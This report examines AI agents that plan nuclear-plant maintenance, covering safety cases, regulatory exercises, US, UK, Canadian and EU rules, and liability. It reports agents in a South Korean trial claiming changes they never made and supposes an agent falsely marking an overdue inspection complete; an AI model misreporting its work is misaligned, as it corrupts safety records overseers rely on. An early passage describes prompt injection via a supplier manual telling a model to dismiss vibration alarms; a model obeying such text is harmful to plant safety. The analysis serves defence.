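The agent and the checker can both fail if they read the same wrong record. Suppose a clerk swaps the labels of pumps A and B in the maintenance database. The agent orders work on the healthy pump, and the checker confirms that the other pump is available, although that pump has a worn bearing. Taking equipment status from a separate control room log helps only if nobody copied the log from that database.

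An attacker could corrupt records. CISA and its partners list prompt injection among the risks specific to AI. The attacker hides an instruction in text that a language model will read, which could be a sentence in a supplier's manual telling the model to treat vibration alarms on a certain pump as sensor errors. Condition reports are another possible route, since any staff member can write one. The agencies also warn that collecting operational data in one place helps attackers plan more targeted damage.

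Ordinary defences such as access control, encryption and audit logs still apply. A conventional checker adds protection because it doesn't interpret free text, so a hidden sentence can't make it ignore a rule. But a careful attacker would aim for a plan that breaks no rules, such as a permitted postponement of the bearing replacement. If the licensee discovers an attack, it must find out when the corruption began, restore records from before that date, and recheck every plan the agent has made since.

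### Four fallbacks

A plant needs a way to plan maintenance when the agent is faulty, under attack or unavailable. Nobody appears to have published figures for how long a nuclear plant could rely on each fallback, so the durations below are rough judgements.

| Fallback | Trigger | Who acts | How long the plant can rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze approved work | The service is down, or a new plan looks suspect | Workweek manager | About a week, or until equipment fails unexpectedly |
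| Plan manually | The freeze runs out, or an urgent repair comes up | Planners and schedulers | Indefinitely with enough qualified staff, otherwise a few weeks |
| Return to the time-based schedule | Engineers no longer trust the agent's diagnoses | Maintenance manager and engineers | Years, if the schedule is up to date |
| Restore an earlier model version | Errors began with an update | Software staff, with engineers' approval | Until the plant or its data change noticeably |

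Freezing the schedule is the quickest option and suits a short loss of service. It is a poor response to a faulty agent, because the approved work may contain the agent's mistakes. The workweek manager would have to recheck that work first, beginning with anything that affects both trains. The manager also needs to know whether the agent stopped halfway through a change. If it had cancelled the old date for pump B's test but not yet entered a new one, the frozen schedule would not include the test.

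Restoring an earlier version of the model helps only if an update caused the problem. If the cause is a new sensor or a corrupted record, the old version will make the same mistake or a worse one. It may also be unable to read the database if the format has changed.

The time-based schedule is the only one of the four that needs neither the agent nor a fresh diagnosis of each machine, but going back to it creates a surge of work. Suppose the agent has stretched the interval for 600 overhauls from two years to three, with the overhauls spread evenly over the three years. When the plant returns to the old interval, about 200 are already overdue. If mechanics can do ten extra overhauls a week, the backlog will take 20 weeks to clear. Until then, the plant still depends on judgements that engineers no longer trust. The licensee can limit the surge by capping how far the agent may stretch an interval.

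### Why does a fallback decay?

Winther and Fredriksen's third claim is that the AI can't stop the old method from working. In maintenance, this can easily become false without any technical fault. If the agent works well for five years, the plant may stop replacing planners who retire. The procedures would still include manual planning, but few people could do it.

At the earlier estimate of 7,500 work orders a year, a reactor unit produces about 144 a week. If a planner can prepare 15 a week, the plant needs about ten planners to keep up. With only four left, it falls behind by 84 a week and has more than 330 unplanned jobs after a month. The four would start with safety-related equipment, but they would also need to judge quickly which other jobs can wait. They may also be out of practice, a concern that Bye and CISA share.

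The baseline schedule also goes out of date. If engineers replace pump A with a new model and update only the agent's data, the old schedule will list the wrong bearing and perhaps the wrong interval. It may also omit jobs for equipment installed after the agent took over. To prevent this, engineers would have to update both schedules with every change to the plant, which offsets some of the labour the agent saves.

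If planners already practise for a few weeks a year without the agent, the licensee can use one of those weeks to test the fallback. It can switch the agent off without notice and have staff build the next schedule by hand. The independent checker can test that schedule as it would test the agent's. If staff can't finish in time, the plant needs more planners or has to give the agent less to do.

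## How could a licensee argue that a maintenance agent is safe?

Testing, human review, an independent checker and a fallback schedule each deal with some of a maintenance agent's mistakes. A licensee has to show that together they deal with enough of them. It can do so with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

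A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "the agent's plans for pumps A and B add very little to the risk of core damage". Its writers break this claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

Suppose the claim is that the agent can't move pump B's periodic test past its last permitted date. The evidence is that engineers submitted 500 plans with late dates and the checker rejected them all. The argument is that every plan has to go through the checker, which reads the dates from records the agent can't edit. If a plan can reach the schedule without going through the checker, the argument fails, even though the checker did reject all 500 plans.

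The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggest starting with a gap analysis, in which the licensee picks the existing engineering standards that fit best, finds where AI doesn't fit them, and decides how to manage the remaining risk. Standards for conventional software apply fully to the checker but only partly to the agent, so the licensee has good reason to base its safety argument on the checker wherever possible.

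The regulators also accept that a benefit can outweigh a risk. In their example, an AI system handles radioactive material in a glove box, a sealed cabinet that people normally reach into through fitted gloves. The system might damage the box, but it spares workers a radiation dose. For pump A, a licensee could argue that the agent orders fewer needless overhauls, so mechanics have fewer chances to reassemble the pump incorrectly. The licensee would have to measure that benefit as carefully as the harm from postponed repairs.

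### Can anyone calculate how often an AI component fails?

An ordinary safety case includes some numerical claims, such as the failure rate of a standby pump. The licensee has no such number for the agent, because in 2024 the three regulators knew of no method for calculating one.

In practice, the licensee has to assume that the agent will sometimes be wrong, at an unknown rate, and show that something else limits the harm. The regulators mention two possibilities: the plant can tolerate the consequences, or an independent and sufficiently reliable system manages them. A document on the characteristics of AI, hosted by the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation, also lists human supervision among the measures against AI failure.

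The licensee still has to understand how the agent can fail, or it can't show that the other systems would catch the failure.

The regulators' statement needs some qualification, because enough error-free tests do put an upper limit on an agent's error rate for similar cases. But the regulators warn that earlier test results can quickly become obsolete if the agent keeps learning in service.

Researchers have since worked on parts of the problem. Godbole and colleagues reported in July 2025 that the NRC was exploring ways to assess the reliability of advanced monitoring technologies, with more demanding assessment where the risk is higher. An Idaho National Laboratory project includes a reliability analysis for control systems that use machine learning, but a controller differs from a planning agent. The evaluation framework by Boring and colleagues doesn't calculate a failure probability.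 None of this work is known to have produced a method that a regulator accepts for a maintenance agent.

### A mock application to the NRC

An exercise by Argonne National Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and the NRC comes closest to a trial run of such a case. Argonne wrote a mock safety application for an AI system, and Sandia, another US government research centre, developed the framework for evaluating it. Vilim, Munson and Dennis (2025) presented the work at an NRC workshop in *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*

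The application concerned the sodium purification system at an Argonne test facility. Some advanced reactors use liquid sodium as coolant, and impurities in the sodium can block pipes. The system's cold trap cools some of the sodium so that the impurities crystallise and stay in the trap. The team classed the system as significant for safety.

PRO-AID, the diagnostic program that compares a physics model with sensor readings, monitored the cold trap and the sensors around it. The Argonne team calibrated the model on training data and calculated the uncertainty of the sensors and the model. PRO-AID then ranked the likely faults but did not plan any maintenance.

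The reviewers first used a table of criteria from Sandia's Trust Calibration Maturity Model to check whether the safety analysis report was ready for review. They then evaluated the system's safety under the same five headings: how well the model performs, whether it might behave unexpectedly in service, whether it is correct, whether someone could tamper with it, and whether people might misread its output or trust it too much.

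The second step led to requests for additional information, which are formal questions that a regulator sends to an applicant. The table pairs some of these requests with questions that a regulator could ask about pump A.

| Question about PRO-AID | Similar question about the pump A agent |
|---|---|
| How did the team divide the data for training, tuning and testing? | Did the agent's training data include any of the test records? |
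| What happens if the team removes a faulty sensor? | If vibration readings are missing, does the agent postpone work or request an inspection? |
| How does the team check its uncertainty estimates? | When the agent reports 90% confidence, is it right nine times in ten? |
| How will staff know that the model needs recalibration? | Who decides that a new lubricant calls for new tests? |
| How does the tool fit into standard maintenance procedures? | Can a proposal reach the schedule without going through the screening committee? |

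Seven of the twelve questions that Vilim and colleagues list are about deployment and operation. They conclude that, while building the system, developers should analyse how people will use it. They also conclude that applicants prepare more thoroughly when they know the criteria in advance, so the readiness table could serve as a checklist.

They also point out that the most accurate model may not make the safest system. An agent that asks for an inspection whenever it is unsure might get fewer diagnoses right than one that always answers, but still be safer. The team left for future work how to derive the required accuracy from the effect on system safety.

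The exercise was an easy test of the method because PRO-AID compares readings with physics equations that an engineer can inspect. An agent built on a language model would be much harder to examine. The presentation includes no scores for PRO-AID and no verdict on whether the application would have passed.

In September 2025, the team expected to publish a full report in early 2026. The NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* page lists a review of the draft on the agenda of a symposium on 12 March 2026. It is unclear whether the final version has appeared.

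Argonne has since used the same facility and PRO-AID to explore a faster way of asking such questions. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) proposes that AI agents pass routine questions and answers between the applicant and the NRC. Dave's team analysed more than 1,200 licensing documents and found that 95% of the interactions raised no issue that blocked the review. This approach would save time, but it is hard to know beforehand which questions will raise a blocking issue. For example, a question about missing vibration readings may look routine, but the applicant may discover while answering it that the maintenance agent treats missing data as normal.

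### Five dimensions, four levels

The Trust Calibration Maturity Model is meant to help people trust an AI system as much as it deserves and no more. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) defines five dimensions of trustworthiness and scores each from level 1 (developers have not addressed it) to level 4 (they have covered it comprehensively). The table gives the criteria in shortened form.

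| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | Known on a similar task | Systematic tests on the actual task, with some measure of uncertainty | All relevant aspects known, including how well people do with the system |
| Bias and robustness | No measurements | Main sources of bias known, at least one measurement of each | Several measurements; users know where the system should not be used | All known forms measured, with estimates of the resulting error |
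| Transparency | Users can't tell how inputs lead to outputs | Users have a rough idea | Users have a faithful but approximate idea | Users have an accurate idea and know the reasons for an output |
| Safety and security | No protection | Protection that users can't verify | Tests against deliberate misuse; only trusted parties see the data | Protection against sophisticated misuse and all known threats |
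| Usability | No interface, or one for developers | Basic interface, some training or documentation | Usability tests and thorough training | Interface adapts to each user |

An expert who knows the system scores it for a specific task. To reach a level, the system must meet every criterion at that level.

Steinmetz and colleagues scored ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, as a tool for answering nuclear science questions. It got level 3 for usability and level 2 for performance, bias and robustness, and safety and security. It got only level 1 for transparency, because outsiders can't inspect the model's internal values. Its good performance on general science questions didn't count as evidence of how well it answers nuclear ones.

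By the same rules, a maintenance agent built on a similar hosted model would probably start at level 2 for performance. Its developers could cite tests on data-centre cooling or electric motors, but none on nuclear maintenance. The agent would start at level 1 for transparency unless the vendor opened the model to inspection.

The performance score measures how well people know the agent's performance, not how good that performance is. An agent that misjudges one bearing in five could reach level 4 if someone had measured its error rate thoroughly enough. A licensee could therefore use the scores to find missing evidence, but not to claim that the agent is safe. Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are partly subjective and consider level 4 an aspiration for most systems. They let the user decide which level a task requires.

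### RegLab and the limits of explanation

An international exercise concluded that explanations are not enough to show that an AI is safe where much depends on it. A licensee would therefore need other evidence in its safety case, even if the agent could explain every plan.

The exercise was the first cycle of RegLab, a project of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's Nuclear Energy Agency (OECD NEA). RegLab is a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators, plant operators and technology developers examine a new technology together before anyone applies to use it. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists supporting organisations from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most are regulators, including the three that produced the 2024 paper.

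The participants examined a hypothetical AI system that looks for anomalies in a plant's live data. They developed a problem statement into a use case and wrote a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards (measures that keep nuclear material from being diverted to weapons) and environmental protection. They then discussed the case over two workshops, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

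They agreed that explanations help to justify an AI system but are not enough on their own when its use has serious implications for safety. For such uses, they wanted several different barriers, such as confirming the AI's output with fixed rules or a physics model, or using the AI only as a second opinion beside conventional analysis. They took the same view of using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. A maintenance agent that lengthens the interval between overhauls raises a similar concern, because the longer interval reduces the plant's safety margin.

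A clear explanation can still be based on a faulty sensor's reading. It may also be untrue, as when agents in the South Korean air-handling trial reported changes they had never made.

The participants' other main concern was data. They wanted evidence that the data are representative and well managed, not just plentiful. They suggested that an independent party should verify the data, that auditors should be able to trace each item, and that the AI should be tightly restricted to the conditions it was trained for. For pump A, the licensee would have to show where each vibration reading came from and that the agent's training covered pumps of the same type in standby service.

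RegLab's findings rest on the judgment of people who would write or review safety cases, not on experiments. The group still regarded the technical justification of AI as an open challenge. According to the NEA, the group recommended setting up working groups to develop standards for verifying AI, practical limits on its use, and ways to manage the remaining risk.

### Could monitoring replace a pump test?

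Idaho National Laboratory led a study for the NRC on how a licensee might use advanced monitoring to meet in-service testing requirements. Explanations were useful in that study because they pointed to a flaw in the model.

Under the testing code, staff must test each pump in the programme every three months and run it for at least two minutes. They can skip the test for a pump that runs more often than that if they can show that it ran under the reference conditions and that they assessed the measurements. The code has alternative rules for licensees with a condition-monitoring programme. The study creates no new rules and doesn't bind the NRC.

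Godbole and colleagues say developers would need to identify how a pump degrades, choose measurements that fit the testing rules, train and validate a model, quantify its uncertainty and explain its outputs. They went through these steps for leaks in the thermal barrier of a reactor coolant pump, using only data from nine simulator runs, at three power levels and three stages of the reactor's operating cycle.

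For leaks of up to 5 gallons a minute, the model's average error was about 0.02 gallons a minute. When the team added random variation of 10% to every input, which is more than real sensors usually have, the average uncertainty was still only 0.11 to 0.12 gallons a minute. Errors were larger when the leak changed quickly.

These figures probably overstate how well the model would perform in a plant. One of its 53 inputs was a simulator flag that corresponds to the leak itself, and a real pump has no such flag. When Godbole and colleagues estimated how much each input contributed to particular outputs, the flag was often among the strongest contributors. The test data also came from the same nine runs as the training data. To use this as evidence, a licensee would have to retrain the model without the flag and test it on separate runs, then on real pumps.

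The result would still not transfer easily to pump A. That pump is idle between tests, so its sensors can't show that it will start. Better analysis could get more information from each test, but it could not replace the test.

### A supervised case for pump A

Suppose a licensee wants the agent to plan maintenance for pumps A and B, while staff still carry out the work and the compulsory tests. The top claim is that the agent's mistakes raise the annual probability of core damage by no more than one in a million, a limit chosen here only for illustration. The case for human-supervised operation might look like this.

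| Claim | Evidence so far | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can propose plans but can't change records or issue work | Tests of its computer account | The licensee can prove this now |
| The checker blocks plans that break a time limit, miss a compulsory test or leave no working pump | Ordinary software tests, plus trials of similar checks on other industrial equipment | The licensee can prove this now, for the rules that engineers have written |
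| The agent seldom misjudges how worn a pump is | Simulator studies and a diagnostic model for feedwater pumps | Weak, because none of it concerns a planning agent |
| Reviewers catch most of the wrong plans that remain | An experiment with online workers, who caught 31% to 82% of errors depending on the type | Missing for maintenance planners |
| Periodic tests and pump B limit the harm from a mistake | PRA and test records | Good, unless the agent makes the same mistake on both pumps |
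| The licensee will notice if the agent or the reviewers get worse | Drift alarms, audits and seeded errors | The methods exist but can take months to show a change |

The licensee knows how to obtain most of the missing evidence. It could replay past schedules and run the agent in shadow mode to see how often the agent misjudges wear. It could also insert errors into plans to measure how many wrong plans its reviewers catch.

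Stein reports that experts verify less when an AI system is highly accurate, so strengthening one of the claims can weaken another. If the licensee improves the agent, the evidence that it seldom misjudges wear gets stronger, but the earlier measurements of the reviewers may no longer apply. The licensee would need to retest the reviewers after each major improvement.

### Where the autonomous case fails

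Under full autonomy, the claim about reviewers disappears and the others have to carry its weight.

| Claim | What is different | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can issue only plans that have passed the checker | Its account now needs permission to issue work | The licensee can prove this with ordinary software tests |
| The checker blocks every dangerous plan | No person looks at the plan before it takes effect | Fails, because a permitted repair for the wrong fault breaks no rule |
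| The agent almost never misjudges how worn a pump is | Nobody corrects its mistakes | Needs new proof from a large number of independent cases |
| Periodic tests and pump B limit the harm from a mistake | More mistakes get this far | Incomplete, because a worn bearing can pass a short test |
| The plant stops using the agent when its accuracy falls | No reviewer is there to notice a run of odd plans | Needs new proof, especially for work the agent leaves out |
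| Staff can take over the planning | They no longer do it every week | Depends on how many qualified planners the plant keeps |

More rules alone can't repair the failed claim, so the case depends on the agent's own accuracy, for which there is the least evidence.

### How accurate would the agent have to be?

The mock review left open how to derive the required accuracy from system safety, but the earlier figures for pump A give a rough estimate. One uncaught decision to postpone the bearing replacement for nine months added about 25 in a million to the probability of core damage. A limit of one in a million per year therefore allows one such mistake every 25 years.

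Suppose the agent makes 100 decisions a year about wear in standby pumps, and every mistake is as serious as this one. The checker catches none of them because they break no rule. Then

allowed error rate = yearly limit / (decisions per year × risk per uncaught mistake × share that reviewers miss)

With no reviewers, this gives 1 / (100 × 25 × 1), or 1 in 2,500. The last column of the table shows how many independent error-free cases the licensee would need to support each rate at 95% confidence.

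| Arrangement | Allowed error rate | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, reviewers catch 80% | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| Supervised, reviewers catch 31% | about 1 in 1,700 | about 5,200 |
| Fully autonomous | 1 in 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Fully autonomous, postponements of no more than two weeks | about 1 in 130 | about 390 |

At 100 decisions a year, a single plant would need 75 years to collect 7,500 cases and 15 years to collect 1,500. Even with supervision, the licensee would therefore need to pool records from many plants. If reviewers catch only 31% of the mistakes, supervision makes the proof only slightly easier. Most real mistakes would do less harm than this one, which would relax all four rates, but a mistake repeated on both pumps would do more harm.

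Limiting the harm from each mistake is a more promising way to argue for autonomy, as the last row shows. If the agent can postpone a repair by no more than two weeks, a wrong postponement adds about 1.3 in a million instead of 25 in a million. The plant could then tolerate a far less accurate agent, and a single plant could collect the evidence in about four years.

The two-week limit must apply to the total delay. It does not help when the agent never recognises a worn bearing as a fault, because then there is no repair to postpone. To cover that case, the licensee could require a person to examine every standby pump whose vibration is rising. The agent would then have full autonomy only over the pumps that show no sign of trouble.

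## What do existing rules require, and who is accountable when the agent is wrong?

A safety case has to satisfy the rules that bind the licensee, but no nuclear regulator is known to have written rules specifically for agents that plan maintenance. The NRC looks at how licensees use AI in activities it already regulates, and says it does not regulate AI as a standalone technology. A maintenance-planning agent in a US plant would therefore come under rules written for people, equipment and ordinary software.

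Many of the documents in this field are not legally binding. The NRC names four sources of binding requirements: laws, its own regulations, licences (including technical specifications) and orders. The NRC's five levels of autonomy and the risk thresholds in NUMARC 93-01 are not among them. In 2026 the NRC proposed to rewrite large parts of its regulations, but a proposed rule has no legal force until the Commission adopts it.

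### Five US rules applied to pump A

The Maintenance Rule places its duties on the licensee as an organisation and does not assign them to any profession. The licensee must assess the risk of each job. It must also review its preventive maintenance at least once per refuelling cycle, with no more than 24 months between reviews. In that review, it balances preventing failures against the time equipment is out of service for maintenance. An agent could draft both the risk assessment and the review. Licensees already use PRA software for the risk assessment, and the rule does not require a person to do the arithmetic.

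Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 sets 18 quality assurance criteria for work that affects safety-related equipment, including maintenance. One criterion requires licensees to identify and correct defects promptly, so an agent that wrongly files a pump failure as routine could put the licensee in breach, even if its average accuracy is high. Another requires staff to work from documented instructions. An agent that picks jobs from an approved list fits this requirement fairly well, but one that writes its own repair steps fits only if somebody approves the steps before mechanics use them.

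Section 50.59 lets a licensee change the plant, or procedures described in its safety analysis report, without asking the NRC first if the change alters no technical specification and passes eight tests. One test is that the change must not more than minimally raise the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions. Safety analysis reports probably contain little about how a screening committee ranks defects, so a licensee might conclude that section 50.59 doesn't apply to a screening agent. The NRC might then first learn of the agent from an inspector. If the section does apply, the licensee has to judge how much the agent changes the likelihood of a malfunction without any accepted way to calculate how often the agent fails.

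The cybersecurity rule, section 73.54, protects digital systems associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness, as well as support systems that could harm those functions if compromised. An agent that only reads exported data and drafts suggestions is probably outside the rule. An agent that can issue work orders for safety-related pumps is much harder to exclude, because an attacker could use its account to leave a pump and its backup unrepaired. Plants usually isolate protected systems behind one-way links, which would rule out a vendor's cloud-hosted model that sends decisions back to the plant.

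Section 50.9 requires the information that a licensee gives the NRC, or must keep under the regulations, to be complete and accurate in all material respects. It makes no exception for software and applies regardless of intent. If the agent marks pump A's overdue inspection as complete to clear the backlog, the licensee has a false record and is in breach, even if no employee knew.

### The NRC's 2024 assessment

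In June 2023, the NRC began to check whether its rules could accommodate AI. The resulting report, published in October 2024, covered the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply. According to the NRC's summary, the current framework is generally sufficient, though clarification or guidance may help in specific areas.

The Southwest Research Institute, a US contractor, did the analysis. It put three questions to each guide: whether a licensee could use AI within the guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether it gave adequate guidance for evaluating it. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that 71 guides had potential gaps, which the institute sorted into eight categories. Three of these are closest to a maintenance agent:

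- **Manual actions:** Some guides imply that an operator or technician will act, which conflicts with software that could do the same thing alone.
- **Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting:** These guides make the same assumption about the people who test and monitor equipment. This category contains the most guides.
- **Autonomous operation:** Some guides explain how to keep the air breathable and radiation low in a control room. If nobody worked there, the guidance might need to focus on protecting equipment.

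The autonomy gap concerns only the conditions in a control room. It does not settle whether the rules would let an agent decide that maintenance on pump A can wait until December.

The regulations contain fewer obstacles to using AI than the guides do. Most regulations require an action without specifying that a human must take it. Licensees can also choose how to do most calculations, but models of emergency core cooling and of fracture toughness (how well metal resists cracking) must be based on physics.

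This is reasonable evidence that the rules permit a maintenance agent, but much weaker evidence that they would stop a bad one. The first two questions tested whether AI would fit into the guides. On the third, the institute often found the guidance insufficient, particularly for calculations that use AI. It recommended new general guides on topics such as data quality, tests that cover rare events, and fail-safe design.

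### What has the NRC done since?

An NRC working group considered nine ways to respond to these recommendations. Dennis (2025) reported in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that the group preferred new guidance, ranging from a desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide on AI. New rulemaking and making no changes were both among its four least preferred options. The group also disliked revising the 71 guides one by one or relying on industry standards for AI. It suggested starting with specific uses already close to deployment, such as online monitoring, and letting each technical area choose its own type of guidance.

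Dennis, a senior data scientist at the NRC, had said earlier that year that the regulations were flexible enough, but that verifying that an AI is explainable makes matters "a little more nuanced." Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that the agency was still deciding whether it needed one central guide. No such guide appears to exist yet. In early November 2026, the NRC's web page still described the 2024 assessment as a foundation for future work.

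The agency's newer strategy documents are mostly about its own use of AI. Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, from September 2025, sets goals to make NRC staff more productive, train them, and build the data and computing systems they need. A refreshed strategy was due within months of the NRC's seventh AI workshop on 15 September 2026. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that Caroline Carusone, the chief AI officer, said at the workshop that the NRC needed to understand what an AI does, what evidence supports it and how it could fail, and that its job was not to decide whether AI is good or bad. She also said the agency was still evaluating where its regulatory approaches might need to change.

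Two weeks later, an executive order led the agency to start replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms refer to the same technologies.

Rules unrelated to AI are changing faster. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months. In March 2026, officials said they were on target to meet the 23 November deadline, with 21 proposed rules published or due by July (*NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, Nuclear News, 2026).

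The most relevant proposal is the NRC's reactor licensing rule of 1 July 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes an option to use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) results in section 50.59 reviews. A licensee could cite core damage frequency, along with defence in depth and safety margins, to show that a change doesn't raise risk more than minimally. This would improve reviews of a new pump but could mislead in reviews of a maintenance agent, because the PRA contains no failure rate for the agent. The calculated risk would stay the same even if the agent were unreliable, and the licensee could take that result as permission to proceed without asking the NRC.

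The same proposal would let some licensees change analytical methods without prior approval if the NRC has approved their programme for verifying models and quantifying uncertainty. The NRC would then review the process and leave individual models to the licensee. The change covers methods described in the safety analysis report, so it wouldn't automatically apply to an agent, but it is a plausible template for handling frequent model updates. Another option, Appendix T, would let those who meet certain conditions replace Appendix B with a graded approach to quality assurance. The NRC could then drop some oversight of suppliers and vendors. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the Commission to review the final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

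The NRC has also proposed replacing decades-old prescriptive requirements on security and fitness for duty with a performance-based framework (NRC, 2026). The Commission has already adopted another rule that could affect a licensee that needs a licence amendment for its agent. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that challenges to amendments will generally follow a 12-month schedule in proceedings that the NRC announces on or after 3 December 2026.

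### People in the UK and Canadian rules

British rules are more specific about who does the work. Each nuclear site licence has 36 standard conditions, and condition 28 requires a maintenance schedule for all plant that may affect safety. A suitably qualified and experienced person must carry out each job, another such person must supervise it, and the supervisor must sign a report when it is finished. If the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has approved part of the schedule, the licensee can't change that part without its permission. Moving pump A's overhaul past its permitted interval would therefore breach the licence, even if the agent's forecast turned out to be right.

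Condition 12 is broader and allows only suitably qualified and experienced people to perform duties that could affect safety. Deciding whether a standby pump needs a new bearing is surely one of those duties. In human-supervised operation, the engineer who approves the plan performs the duty, using the agent as a tool. Under full autonomy, a licensee would have to argue that whoever set up the agent performed the duty months earlier, without ever seeing the pump's readings.

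ONR has tried to learn about AI by working through cases with industry. It ran a pilot regulatory sandbox on AI with the Environment Agency in 2022 and 2023, and later supported the international RegLab exercise. These trials help regulators and developers understand each other but don't grant any approvals. The Nuclear Institute's *AI4Nuclear*, a strategy for the UK sector, proposes going further with an assurance framework and test facilities where developers could replay safety-critical scenarios. In the US, industry asked the NRC at its 2024 workshop to consider sandboxes for safety-related AI, according to Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop*.

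Canadian regulations require a licensee to have enough qualified workers to run the plant safely. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's document on maintenance programmes, REGDOC-2.6.2, becomes binding when an operating licence cites it. Canada has no known nuclear rule on AI agents, and the paper its regulator wrote with ONR and the NRC sets out only principles.

The IAEA's safety standards require the operating organisation to establish effective maintenance, testing and inspection programmes and to remain responsible for safety when it buys services. These standards bind a licensee only where national law or a licence adopts them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety binds the countries that have joined it, and Article 9 requires them to place prime responsibility for safety on the licence holder.

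### Does the EU AI Act cover a maintenance agent?

The European Union's AI Act might cover an agent that plans work on a nuclear plant's standby pumps, but its wording is ambiguous. The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating the supply of electricity.

It is unclear whether a maintenance-planning agent is a "safety component" under the EU AI Act. The Act's definition includes a component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, which fits an agent that leaves both standby pumps with worn bearings. But the Act's introductory text says that safety components of critical infrastructure directly protect the infrastructure or people, as systems that monitor water pressure do. A maintenance agent protects people indirectly, by planning the work that mechanics do on the pumps. The Act also exempts some systems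 that only do preparatory or narrow procedural tasks, which would probably cover a tool that searches old condition reports.

A cautious licensee would treat an agent that decides on safety-related repairs as high-risk. The agent's provider would then have to manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, build in logging, and design the agent so that people can oversee and stop it. The licensee would have to assign that oversight to competent people. The Act doesn't require them to approve every plan, so it wouldn't forbid full autonomy outright.

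These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment moved the date for this category to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties generally apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly. European nuclear law applies in the meantime, and under the EU's nuclear safety directive the licence holder can't delegate its responsibility.

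### One missed repair and four parties

Suppose pump A, at a US plant, shows rising vibration in March. An agent recommends waiting until December to replace the bearing. A start-up built the agent on another company's language model and sold the agent to the licensee. An engineer approves the plan. In August the reactor trips. Pump A starts, then seizes after six hours. Pump B keeps cooling the reactor, and nobody is hurt.

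The NRC would start with the licensee. If the bearing was too worn for the pump to do its job, the pump had been out of service for months when the limit was 72 hours. The licensee would then have to report this in writing within 60 days, and inspectors could also cite it for failing to correct a known defect promptly. Blaming the vendor wouldn't help, because under Appendix B a licensee may delegate quality assurance work to contractors but remains responsible for it.

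Inspectors grade such findings green, white, yellow or red by the risk they added, regardless of whether a person or an agent chose the date. On the earlier figures, the loss of pump A raises core damage frequency by 34 in a million per year. Over five months, this adds about 14 in a million to the probability of core damage, which would be yellow, the second most serious grade. If the bearing became too worn only halfway through those months, the increase falls to 7 in a million and the grade to white.

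The licensee's best defence would be that nobody could have foreseen the failure, because the NRC makes such findings only where the licensee could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. An unexpected error inside a language model would probably not count as unforeseeable, because the vibration readings were in the plant's own records and a licensee that deploys an agent with an unknown error rate can foresee that it will sometimes be wrong.

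The approving engineer has less to fear from the NRC than from the employer. The NRC can act against individuals for deliberate misconduct, which means they knew their actions were wrong. An engineer who read the trend and trusted a bad forecast made an honest mistake, but one who signed for a review that never took place may have knowingly made a false record, which is much more serious. A licensee that gives one engineer hundreds of plans to approve each day makes false signatures likely, so investigators should look at the workload before they blame the engineer.

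The start-up's responsibility depends mostly on how the licensee bought the agent. If the licensee bought it as ordinary office software, the start-up has only the obligations in its contract. If the purchase counts as a safety-related service, such as analysis tied to the pump, the licensee must pass its quality requirements on to the start-up and check that the start-up meets them. The start-up then also comes under 10 CFR Part 21, the rule on reporting defects. It must evaluate a suspected defect, normally within 60 days, and tell the NRC if the defect could create a substantial safety hazard. If it can't make this judgement itself, it must inform its customers so that they can.

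It isn't clear which category a maintenance agent belongs to. Licensees have traditionally treated planning software as an office tool because qualified people checked its output, but that reasoning weakens as those checks become less thorough. A third route is commercial-grade dedication, in which the licensee or vendor shows that an ordinary product is good enough for a safety-related job. They identify the characteristics that matter, such as a bearing's dimensions and hardness, and verify each one. There is no agreed list of such characteristics for language models.

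The model supplier sells the same model to banks and schools and may not know that a nuclear plant uses it. Part 21 generally doesn't cover a commercial product that nobody has dedicated for safety-related use, so if the supplier discovers that an update makes the model misread trends in tables of numbers, it may have no duty to warn the plant. The licensee can fix this only through contracts. It could require the start-up to freeze the model version, give notice before any change, and obtain the same promises from the supplier. The EU AI Act helps a little by requiring suppliers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do.

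### Who pays for the damage?

In the August failure, no radioactive material escapes, so nuclear liability law does not apply. The losses are a ruined pump and several weeks of electricity sales, and the contracts determine who bears them. Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at roughly the fees paid. A utility that paid $500,000 for the agent and lost $1 million a day for 20 days might recover only $500,000 of its $20 million loss.

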